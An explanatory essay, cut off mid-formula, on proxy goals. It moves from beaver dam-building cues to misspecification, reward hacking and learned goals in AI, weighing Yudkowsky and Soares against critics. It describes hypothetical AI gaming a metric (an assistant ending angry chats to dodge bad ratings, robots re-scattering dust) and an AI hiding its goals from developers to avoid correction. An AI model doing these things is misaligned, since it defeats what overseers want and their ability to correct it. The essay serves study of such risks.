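# Proxy Objectives and Intended Outcomes: How Goal-Directed Agents Produce Effects Their Design Did Not Value

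## The terms: designs, drives, proxies and side effects

Beavers dam streams, and the ponds behind the dams spread into wetlands where many other species live. As far as anyone knows, no beaver builds a dam for the sake of the wetland. In the same way, animals, people, firms and AI systems pursue goals that stand in for something else, and their actions have effects that played no part in those goals or in the processes that produced them. Such a stand-in is called a proxy, which is something an agent can measure or learn that correlates with the real aim under some conditions but not others.

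A beaver's goal in building is less obvious than it looks. The best-known experiments are by Lars Wilsson, a Swedish biologist who described his captive colony in *My Beaver Colony* (1968). Kirkus Reviews (1968) reported that a recording of running water was enough to start a captive male, which Wilsson had raised from the age of four days, building in his tub. *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, published by Mental Floss, gives a fuller account. Young beavers that Wilsson reared in isolation built near-perfect dams at their first attempt when he released them into running water. In still or very slow water they didn't build until he played the sound of running water through a speaker, and then they built on top of the speaker. They did so even on a dry concrete floor. In another test, a clear pipe let water escape through the dam silently and in plain view while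 a speaker played the sound of running water. The beavers covered the speaker and left the pipe alone.

Most readers who know of the pipe test learned about it from popular retellings. Mental Floss appears to follow an earlier one, Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver*, so the two are probably not fully independent sources. *On Beavers, Nature's Perfect Tech Analogy*, from The Last Word on Nothing, tells a similar story in which beavers living away from water heaped sticks and leaves on a hidden tape recorder. It takes the story from a book by Ashley Shew and does not name the researchers.

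Field observations fit the loudspeaker story less well. In *Building activity of beavers*, Żurowski (1992) followed reintroduced beavers in two Polish lake districts and recorded 27 dams at 17 sites. Before the beavers built, a person could hear the water flowing at only one of those sites. He never found a beaver building a dam along the Krutynia, a river with many noisy obstacles and plenty of winter food. He concluded that safety is the main motive, and that beavers may mostly use the sound of water to detect damage to their dam. The quiet sites do not rule sound out, because a beaver may hear flow that a person cannot. The Krutynia is better evidence that sound alone is not enough to make beavers build, since it is more than a metre deep and a beaver there has little need of a dam. In *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, Hartman (1975) separated the sound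 from the flow for one young beaver, and the animal avoided the sound. More recently, *Environmental cues influence timing and location of construction activity*, a drone survey of 20 colonies in Montana, linked the start of trail clearing, a stage before dam building, to a narrow range of stream flow rates. According to its summary, the case for a single running-water cue rests mainly on captive animals.

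So the loudspeaker is fair evidence that sound can set off building, but weak evidence that a beaver wants only quiet. In Wilsson's later account, as Żurowski summarises it, rising water in the burrow sets off lodge building, which activates the impulse to dam, and the sound of flow strengthens that impulse. Similar uncertainty applies to any agent, because an observer always has to infer its goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit the same behaviour until somebody arranges a case in which they would lead to different actions.

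### Four things in one dam

The drive exists because of natural selection, the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over the generations. Biologists measure that success as inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism passes on its genes through its own offspring and through the help it gives relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A beaver that helps a full sibling rear two extra kits passes on, on average, as many copies of its genes as it would through one extra kit of its own. No one chooses which variants spread, and whether selection has a "goal" in more than a figurative sense is disputed.

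Dams help beavers leave descendants by creating deep water. According to the review *Beaver*, by Brazier and colleagues, beavers feel safe from predators in deep, slow water, and they build dams mostly on small streams, normally less than 0.7 metres deep, where they cannot otherwise move about safely. Żurowski adds that a dam can give them safe access to new areas of winter food. Philosophers of biology call such an effect a selected-effect function, meaning an effect of a trait that explains why selection preserved the trait.

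The beaver pursues something more immediate, which may be covering the noise, stopping the flow or getting into deeper water. Any of these would have worked as a proxy in the streams where beavers evolved. Shew's explanation of the noise, reported in The Last Word on Nothing, is that a stream tends to be loudest where it is narrowest, which is also the best place for a dam. But the drive persists where the original reason for it is gone. People brought beavers to Patagonia for their fur in 1946, and the animals still build dams there although they have no natural predators, as a civil engineer describes in Practical Engineering's *Are Beavers Actually Good at Dams?* He says a Patagonian pond is of little use to a beaver. That may go too far, since a pond can still help with food, but beavers there no longer need the protection from predators that was much of the drive's original benefit.

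The direct result, when things go well, is a pond. On dry concrete it is a heap of sticks.

A beaver dam's other effects come after the pond. Dams push water sideways onto the floodplain, where it forms varied wetlands and soaks into the ground. They also flood pastures, clog culverts and sometimes break. On the morning of July 7, 1984, an Amtrak train with 294 people aboard ran onto a stretch of track near Essex Junction, Vermont, where about 80 feet of embankment had washed away beneath the rails. Five people died and 29 were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train No. 60, the Montrealer* (1985) attributes the accident to a flash flood on Redman Creek, a brook a few feet wide. Five to eight inches of rain had fallen along the storm's track in about eight hours, in an area where the previous 24-hour record was 4.49 inches. A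 series of beaver dams upstream then gave way, probably one after another, starting with an abandoned, decaying dam at the top. In ordinary rain, the same dams had held back the runoff and evened it out.

### Three gaps

Between what somebody wants, what an agent pursues and what actually happens there are three places where things can come apart.

One gap is between what a designer wants from an agent, the intended outcome, and what the designer measures or writes down, the stated objective. A wild beaver has no designer, so this gap arises only when a person sets an objective for it. Suppose a county releases beavers to protect a town from floods and judges the scheme by the number of dams standing. By that measure, Redman Creek was doing well until the night of the storm. AI researchers call this kind of gap misspecification.

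The objective that shaped an agent can also differ from the goal the finished agent has. The shaping process is whatever produces the agent and its goals, such as natural selection, breeding, training or an engineer's design. Natural selection favoured beavers that left more offspring, and it produced an animal that responds to noise and water depth. For AI systems, the corresponding term is goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For beavers, the concrete floor and Patagonia are both new conditions.

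The last gap is between an agent's goal and its side effects, which are results of the agent's actions that have no weight in that goal. Wetlands are side effects of the beaver's drive, and so was the derailment.

In plain failure, an agent falls short of what it is trying to do, and explaining this doesn't require a difference between two goals. For example, at one of Żurowski's sites, the spring flow kept washing out a poorly maintained extra dam, and the beavers rebuilt it three times.

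### The same gaps in a trained system

A hypothetical online shop wants an assistant that solves its customers' problems. Its engineers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network chats with customers, who each leave a rating of one to five stars.

The stars are the reward, a number that the training program assigns to a piece of behaviour and uses to decide how to change the network. Training makes behaviour that scores well more likely, even if the network contains no representation of the score, so the word "reward" is misleading in suggesting a treat.

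Training changes the network's parameters by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program estimates whether a small increase would improve or worsen the score, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction of improvement and repeats the process with new conversations. This score is the training objective, which engineers usually write as a loss, L, so that lower is better. Each round replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. The engineers choose L, but they do not choose what the trained network will pursue (its learned goal) and cannot determine it from the formula.

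Customers rate the chat as soon as it ends, before they know whether the refund will arrive, so a confident wrong answer can earn five stars. This is misspecification, because the stars are not what the shop wanted. If the assistant raises its average rating by ending angry conversations before the rating form appears, it is reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective or test in a way that defeats its purpose. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people make it a target.

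Suppose also that nearly all the customers in training were private shoppers who enjoyed a compliment, and that the finished assistant flatters. The shop then offers it, with no further training, to trade buyers, who find flattery tiresome and give it two stars, but it keeps flattering them. This serves neither the shop's aim nor the shop's measure. Better star ratings in the original training would not necessarily have prevented it, because flattery and high ratings went together among private shoppers.

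*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training data are ambiguous between being helpful and getting people to say that one has been helpful. If the two always coincide in the data, the data cannot determine which one a system learns. The same page attributes the flattery of current AI systems to a basic drive, something like an instinct, that training reinforced. This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not separate two possible faults. If users gave high ratings to flattery, a flattering system is doing what its objective rewarded, and the fault lies in the objective. Only flattery that persists even when it lowers the system's ratings shows that the system learned a goal different from its objective. The first fault calls for a better measure, and the second for more varied training or a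 closer look at what the system learned.

The third gap would remain even if the assistant's goal matched the shop's exactly. Suppose the assistant asks every customer for a model number because this helps it solve problems faster. The shop's engineers read the logs and discover a faulty batch of kettles weeks early. The assistant also promises next-day replacements, which keep the warehouse staff working late. Neither result is part of the assistant's goal.

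### Side effects, and for whom

Whether something is a side effect depends on whose goal one has in mind. The wetland is a side effect of the beaver's drive, but it is the intended outcome for conservationists who release beavers to restore a river.

"Useful" and "harmful" are also relative, but to the interests of whoever the effect reaches. Polish farmers routinely tore down the dams that Żurowski's beavers built in drainage ditches, and people left the dams intact at only 7 of his 17 sites. The farmers wanted to get rid of water that the beavers needed for the winter. Calling an effect harmful is therefore incomplete without specifying whom it harms. Practical Engineering similarly argues that calling something "good" for the environment is a judgement about which outcome to put first. The judgement can also change with the weather, as it did at Redman Creek, where the dams steadied the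 stream that ran under the railway until the night they failed.

Side effects also differ in whether the agent foresaw them. The beavers presumably knew nothing about trains. The railway understood the danger, and in 1978 it had removed a large dam just above the culvert and killed the beavers so that they could not rebuild. But it did not know about the dams farther upstream, which were remote and well hidden, and the Safety Board judged that nobody could reasonably have detected them. Better information would have helped, because the railway already cared about its embankment.

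The agent foresees other side effects but gives them no weight. More knowledge does not prevent these. A shop assistant that could predict the warehouse shifts perfectly would still make the same promises if nothing in its goal referred to the staff. (An effect that the agent weighs, and accepts for the sake of something it values more, is a trade-off rather than a side effect in the sense used here.) The bleakest forecasts about AI mostly concern side effects that the AI foresees but gives no weight. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a system with no resentment towards people will cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

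Four views of these gaps recur in the literature. The first is that a process which shapes an agent through its behaviour will leave it with drives that stop serving their purpose once the agent becomes more capable or its surroundings change. Critics reply that animal evolution is a poor guide to AI, because training differs from natural selection in the ways that matter: engineers choose the data, inspect the results and correct them. The third view is that, even without a failure of learning, a capable agent that pursues an objective far enough will damage anything people value that the objective omits. The fourth is that effects can be good, and reliable enough for others to build on, even when no agent's goal includes them.

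## The case that trained drives will part from their purpose

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all of humanity at every kind of mental work, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Soares is its president. Much of their case rests on what natural selection did to squirrels and people. That part of the case is far older than the book and began in a dispute among evolutionary biologists that had nothing to do with AI.

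### Organisms as adaptation-executers

In the 1980s many biologists explained a behaviour by showing how it helped an animal or person leave more descendants in present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, objected that present circumstances cannot have caused an adaptation, a feature that selection built up because it helped earlier organisms reproduce. An organism receives its genes at conception, and the selection that shaped them took place at least a generation before. If its behaviour still suits its surroundings, that is because they resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

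They also suggested why people make this mistake. Some brains contain mechanisms that steer behaviour towards a particular state, such as a full stomach. Selection is a feedback process too, and it moves a population towards variants that reproduce better. Because the two processes look alike, people wrongly infer from "selection favours fitness" that "organisms seek fitness".

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) argues that selection acts on the link between information and behaviour. A herring gull chick pecks at a red dot on its mother's beak, which makes her bring up food. A chick that doesn't peck starves. A robot with silicon chips in place of neurons could peck at the same dot, so selection is "blind" to the machinery inside, apart from effects such as how much energy it uses. Tooby and Cosmides made this point about hardware, but the argument about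 AI depends on the larger claim that selection is just as blind to motives. A chick that pecked would survive whether it did so out of hunger, out of a love of red or as part of a plan to have grandchildren.

Tooby and Cosmides's treatment of kinship illustrates how much an animal would have to know to pursue fitness itself. A mechanism for helping relatives has an advantage if it produces help whenever C < rB, where C is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is the chance that the two share a given gene by descent. For full siblings, r is 1/2. An animal cannot observe r, but it can observe who suckled from the same mother, which they suggest as a possible cue. If an unrelated orphan joins the litter, r is zero and helping it lowers the helper's fitness, but an animal that relies on the cue will help anyway.

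Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on Read the Sequences, takes its title from this work. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the original passage, in which Tooby and Cosmides explain that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and adjust that individual's behaviour. The wiki adds that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky's own comparison is with a Phillips screwdriver. Its designer had a purpose in mind, but the screwdriver does not reshape itself to serve that purpose when the screw is a flat-head.

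### From behaviour to catastrophe in five steps

Yudkowsky and Soares carry the same reasoning over from animals to AI systems. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection and gradient descent both keep whatever produces successful behaviour, regardless of the motive behind it.
2. Simple drives turn up first, because they work before the agent understands what they are for.
3. Many different drives would have produced the same record of success, so the record does not single out the one that the designers had in mind.
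4. A more capable agent finds new options, and some of them satisfy the drive without serving its purpose.
5. The agent takes those options, because it cares about the drive and not the purpose, and a capable enough agent will remake the world to get more of them.

If Anyone Builds It uses the squirrel as an example of a simple drive that evolved before deliberate planning could. It imagines a squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and stores nuts as a calculated way of surviving until spring. Such an animal is possible in principle, but it would need to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any could have had such a brain. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, so the urge spread, and today's squirrels hoard without needing to know why. They do it inefficiently. The few studies that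 Yudkowsky and Soares mention found that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70 percent of the nuts they hide. The urge spread because it was easy to find by chance and better than nothing, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to pick up mechanisms in AI systems for the same reason.

The taste for sweetness shows how new options can separate a drive from its purpose. Sugar and fat were scarce for early humans, flavour went together with nutrition, and nutrition went together with having children. A liking for sweet things was therefore a proxy for a proxy. Yudkowsky points out in *Adaptation-Executers* that ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, supplies the taste with almost none of the energy that made the taste useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's obedience could become separated from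 its purpose in a similar way. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson's 2025 review of their book, quotes their warning that a powerful AI might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience".

Contraception is a more telling case because people who use it generally know the biological function of sex, and knowing it does not make them want what natural selection favoured. (Population figures would be needed to show how far contraception has lowered human reproduction.) By analogy, an AI could fully understand what its designers intended and still be no more inclined to do it.

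The last step requires agents that pursue their goals with some persistence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will build them. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that curing a disease such as cancer may take a system that plans, runs its own experiments and keeps going despite obstacles. Early humans who worked persistently for a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than those who were idle, even though neither goal was fitness. Similarly, training on hard problems could favour tenacity in an AI whose target is slightly wrong, because pursuing that target still gets results in training.

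### Sweeping, vacuuming and other proxies

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the argument a more exact form. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for the outputs or plans that score highest on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't searching for anything. The person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that improve a score. If the network it produces also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, there are two optimisers and each has its own objective. O_base is the training objective. O_mesa is the learned goal, by which the network scores its own plans ("mesa" stands for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). The two are related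 like this:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

As before, θ denotes the network's parameters. The policy π_θ is the behavior they produce, and E is an expected value. Training picks the parameters θ* whose policy does best on O_base. It never scores O_mesa, which affects the result only through the policy, so two networks with different goals get the same score if they behave alike in training.

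In one of the paper's examples, every door in a maze happens to be red. The reward is for reaching a door, so an agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and the maze also contains other red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Better data do not always help. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay is evidence that the lamp is what counts. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses both press as often as they can, so a process that selects agents only by their behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

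Hubinger and colleagues call a network proxy-aligned if it pursues a proxy for its training objective and so does well on that objective in training. They distinguish two special cases by the direction of causation between the proxy and the training objective, and illustrate both with a cleaning robot whose training objective is a clean floor.

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the learned goal directly causes the training objective to rise. Suppose a robot trained to keep a floor clean learns the goal of sweeping a dusty floor as many times as possible. In training, dust arrives on its own and the robot sweeps it up. The clean floor is a side effect of the sweeping, as the wetland is a side effect of the beaver's dam-building. When the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust back over the floor, it does so in order to sweep again. This raises its sweeping count, but the floor no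 longer stays clean.

In instrumental alignment, doing better on the training objective helps an agent achieve its learned goal, so it pursues the objective as a means to that goal. For example, a robot trained to clean floors might learn the goal of collecting as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the floor is the easiest source of dust, so the robot cleans it. If somebody then puts a potted plant in the room, the robot vacuums the soil instead because it is a richer source, even though cleaning the floor would still collect dust.

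Both are special cases of a pattern in which a third factor increases both the learned goal and the training objective. Sweet taste seems to fit the general pattern better than either special case. Eating ripe fruit provides both pleasure and nourishment, while a sweetener provides the pleasure without the nourishment. Contraception similarly allows sex without conception.

The paper also describes a robot that would go wrong even if its surroundings never changed. It wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. It cleans very well until it learns enough about the world to see its mistake, and then it stops. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment. It illustrates why people who hold this view do not expect greater intelligence to make an AI safer.

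One reason training might find proxies rather than the real objective is that proxies can take less computation to pursue. If people cared directly about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas avoiding pain requires no such calculation. Another reason is the order in which abilities develop. Pursuing a proxy improves a network's performance as soon as the network can tell which actions promote the proxy, but pursuing the objective itself may also require a model of how the proxy relates to it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a system might become good at proxies first and then "possibly" become better aligned.

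They were also cautious about the biology, describing evolution in a footnote as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They noted that early humans could not have learned from their senses that DNA existed, so caring about genes would have required an inborn model of them. Machine learning seemed different to them, since an AI system may well have read a description of what its designers want. In 2019 they judged that existing systems did not produce dangerous optimisers of this kind and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

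### Extinction without malice

The extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict does not require an AI to resent people, because people use land, energy and materials that it could put to other uses. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and judges every action by the number of cubes that result. It would regard a city as neither good nor bad in itself, but could use the city's space and metal. They stress that this is a simplification and expect real AI preferences to be far messier. A future with flourishing people in it is a very specific outcome, and an agent has no reason to bring it about unless its goals require it. The book compares this with people's indifference to whether their homes contain a prime number of stones, a comparison Clara Collier quotes in *More Was Possible*,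 her 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk.

According to Collier, the book discusses whether an AI might spare people because they could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets, or because it might not care enough to kill them. She found some of the book's answers good and others less convincing.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an agent can find things out without being curious, by estimating what information is worth. Suppose that digging up an odd patch of soil costs five coins' worth of effort and that one such patch in a hundred hides a thousand coins. The expected find is worth ten coins, so digging is worthwhile even for an agent with no interest in soil. This gives reason to doubt the hope that any really intelligent system would be curious or kind, and so would value at least some of what people value. The post separates three meanings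 of "curiosity": the behaviour that is useful for learning about the world, the drive that produces this behaviour in humans, and the enjoyment that people value for its own sake. An AI needs the behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or care about the enjoyment.

One commenter on that post suggested that the same is true of kindness. An agent may behave kindly because it benefits from doing so, without valuing kindness or the people who receive it. If kindness no longer benefits the agent, it will continue to be kind only if it values kindness.

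Yudkowsky and Soares think such an agent could not be persuaded to take up these feelings later. The cube-maker can correctly predict that if it made itself seek happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that this would lead to fewer cubes, and it bases its decisions on cubes. A person who turned down a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes would be reasoning in the same way.

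This argument is persuasive about what an already capable AI would adopt, but less so about what training would produce. Another commenter on the post asked how a system becomes clever enough to calculate the value of information, and argued that a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get there. The squirrel example supports this objection, because if simple drives come before understanding, training should find a drive to explore early. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* partly concedes this, saying that some AI systems may develop instincts about information, but that these are unlikely to match human curiosity and an AI might replace them with a more efficient calculation. The remaining claim, that human-like feelings are not guaranteed, is weaker than the claim that they will be absent.

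### How far each step reaches

The evidence from animals shows that drives can diverge from what they were selected for. Selection acted on behaviour and produced people, who are highly capable but mostly do not care how common their genes become. The formula from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the same thing could happen in a network, since networks with different goals can get the same score.

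It is harder to say whether divergence is likely. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical post, reconstructs the usual reasoning in three steps: evolution is like a loss function, humans do not want to minimise that loss, and therefore AIs will not want to minimise theirs. In that form, the argument generalises from one case. Yudkowsky and Soares add a counting argument that there are a great many ways to perform well in training and very few of them end well. But the number of possible goals settles the odds only if training is about equally likely to produce any of them, and it isn't, because networks tend towards simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues expect this tendency to favour proxies, because in most cases several proxies will be simpler than the true objective. That is a reasonable guess about creatures that evolved with no concept of genes, but it is much less certain for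 a network whose training text is full of accounts of what people want.

The biological cases support the prediction that an AI's goals will differ from its training objective, but they give much less support to the prediction that those goals will be unrecognisable. Someone who knew only that selection favoured well-nourished apes would find a desire for ice cream strange, but ice cream is sweet and fatty, like the foods those apes sought out.

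A learned goal leads to disaster only if it also leaves out something people cannot do without and the AI is too powerful for anyone to correct in time. The examples of the squirrel and the sweet tooth have no bearing on either condition. When people use contraception, nobody is wronged, because natural selection has no interests to damage, and it does not intervene to correct them.

### Whether the argument proves too much

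Several reviewers complained that the book barely justifies its central step, from how AI systems are trained to the claim that they will end up with alien goals. Collier argues that the book uses facts about current AI when they help its case and relies on pure reasoning when they don't. The book emphasizes that engineers grow AI systems by training them rather than building them part by part, but she points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would build AI by hand. Growing them might even weaken his case, because they grow on human text, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She wrote in 2025 that when chatbots have harmed people, the motives have not been especially alien, since flattery keeps users engaged, which makes money.

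Her other main complaint is that the book hardly defends the idea of a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, without which developers would have more than one chance to get things right. She reports Yudkowsky's reply that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. If Anyone Builds It gives the fullest answer on how training leads to goals. It explains the squirrel's story in detail, adding that this is only one example of how things could go wrong, and says that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications. This supplies the mechanism that reviewers found missing, but it does not show how far an AI's goals would end up from the intended ones, which the case for extinction depends on.

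Hanson objects that the argument, if it worked, would count against far more than AI. In his review, he asks readers to divide all future creatures whose values change, through selection or training, into a small "us" and a much bigger "them". By the book's reasoning, "they" will kill us because they will be more powerful than we are and we cannot predict what they will want, and this would apply even to our own great-grandchildren. Some people he talked to answered that AI will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He replies that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that we can learn nothing from an AI's training about what it will later want, and that all influence over an AI must come early. There might instead be a long period in which people respond to what AI systems do and reward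 the behaviour they like.

The doubt about early influence is the most damaging of these objections because it challenges the assumption that nobody can correct the AI in time. The objection about descendants is weaker. A reply beneath the review compares it to concluding that any change to an engine's design must ruin it because most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine. Random changes will wreck an engine, but people who understand engines may well improve one with careful changes. Likewise, values can last if those who hold them deliberately pass them on. This answers Hanson, but it implies that people should also worry about human culture, which drifts without anyone steering it.

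The case also depends heavily on which kind of change training is. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that today's AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not that of an engineer designing a machine from first principles.

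## The case that training is unlike natural selection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks training a neural network is much more like the years in which a person learns than like natural selection. Natural selection changes genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain that learns, including the circuitry that makes some experiences rewarding and others unpleasant. What a person comes to value depends on years of learning under that circuitry, since no genome contains a wish to become a dentist or a fondness for a particular song.

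### Two levels of learning

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly responds to a forecast about AI abilities. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden spread of an AI's abilities to many fields at once, just as the methods that kept its goals acceptable stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, in which brains improved slowly for millions of years and then people developed cities and science very quickly by evolutionary standards.

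Pope explains that jump with rough arithmetic. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person goes through about 1.2 billion adjustments for every step of natural selection. He argues that other animals lose everything they learn when they die, but human culture let some of it survive. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than the genes. On this account, brains had always learned fast, and the jump came from people preserving more of what they learned rather than from a sudden improvement in learning itself.

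AI developers have no comparable reserve to release, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it produces. To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective does not include what people want, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, whose exploding cars would teach a manufacturer nothing about the safety of fuel tanks.

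Pope treats human values in the same way. Nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. A child born now learns from soft drinks and screens, while a child born 50,000 years ago learned from honey and roots. Pope calls these different training runs, so it is unsurprising that the two adults differ. In the usual account, by contrast, selection trained people in the ancestral environment and their goals misfire in the modern world. Pope's ancient and modern humans are more like two shop assistants, one trained on private shoppers and the other trained from scratch on trade buyers, than like the assistant that flattered trade buyers, which was one system in two settings.

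This is a good objection to treating all human behaviour as a single failure of generalisation, but it works less well for inborn drives. Newborns already like sweet tastes, so selection did shape that liking in one environment, and people then encountered sucralose in another.

The scope of Pope's argument therefore depends on how much of human motivation is learned. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. He noted that another school, which includes Steven Pinker and Tooby and Cosmides, gives this learning a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

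### What a reward does to a network

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which credits many conversations with Pope, looks at what happens inside the training process itself. It concerns reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based training that the shop used. In one of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, each round changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π_θ(a)

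Here a is the action the network took, π_θ(a) is the probability it gave that action, R is the reward and η is again the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes the same action more likely. R multiplies the gradient after the action has been taken, so it sets how far the parameters move, and a negative R moves them the opposite way. As with the shop's stars, the network need not represent R, let alone want it.

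Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a trainer rewards an agent for eating pizza. A reward optimiser would skip the pizza if it could set off the reward directly. But if the agent never found a way to do that in training, no update strengthened that behaviour, and the updates it did receive strengthened whatever led it to pizza. A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to methods in which the agent does not learn a model of the world to plan with, so the essay does not cover systems that search ahead for the moves with the highest predicted score.

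Turner and the defenders of the evolution argument agree that a trained agent need not want the quantity that its training increased. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as evidence that developers cannot choose what an AI wants. Turner sees it as the normal result of reinforcement and thinks it can be harmless. The shop, for example, would much rather have an assistant that likes solving problems than one that likes stars. Turner's essay gives good reason to doubt that this kind of training will usually produce an AI obsessed with its own reward, but it does not establish what the AI will care about instead.

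### Breeders, dogs and hens

One weakness of human learning as a model for training is that nobody outside the brain sets its rewards. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a LessWrong post from around January 2026, points out that the inborn reward system often reinforces bullying, cheating and violence, and parents have to work against it. Breeders have more control because they choose which animals reproduce and the surroundings those animals live in, as AI developers choose the reward and the training data.

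The post uses dogs as its test case. People did not breed dogs for reproductive success in general, so a dog's indifference to its genes is no more a failure than the indifference of Turner's pizza-eater to reward. How dogs behave towards people is the better measure, and the results are fairly reassuring. The post lists a strong hormonal response to human faces, smaller adrenal glands than wolves have, and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the post also concedes that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might decide that humans make mediocre owners and replace them with better ones.

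Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reach a similar position from the philosophy of biology. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit their features. He concluded that selection would make them selfish and hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs in a kennel meet the same conditions, but owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so the docile ones multiply. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, and the three conditions don't specify who selects or why.

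Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. By that test cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. This does not make them safe, since an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would also have domesticated them, and people have bred some dogs to be vicious. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind competition among them could then be very dangerous.

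An AI that understood how its developers were choosing could also behave well in order to be chosen. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose cube-maker is not selfish to begin with. It wants cubes, and it would hide this because developers who noticed might change it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside such arguments, in which self-protection is a means to some other goal.

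Selective breeding can also produce traits the breeder did not want. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives two examples. Breeders who kept the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got hens that were more aggressive and made their neighbours lay less. Selecting insects for small subpopulations produced insects that ate larvae, rather than insects that bred less, as one might have expected. The optimist accepts both cases and blames careless selection. The breeders had selected hens for laying more eggs than their neighbours, and bullying was the simplest way to do that. In the terms used for the shop assistant, this is misspecification, and it shows that choosing the criterion helps only as far as the chooser understands what it favours.

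Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, work out a case in which the favoured behaviour is surprising even though the criterion is fully known. Copies of an agent all face the same choice between completing a task and keeping to a rule of conduct. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the task, in the rest it rewards good conduct, and only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time. But if all of them do so, the whole line dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. When a share p of the copies does the task, long-run growth depends, apart from a constant, on

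0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)

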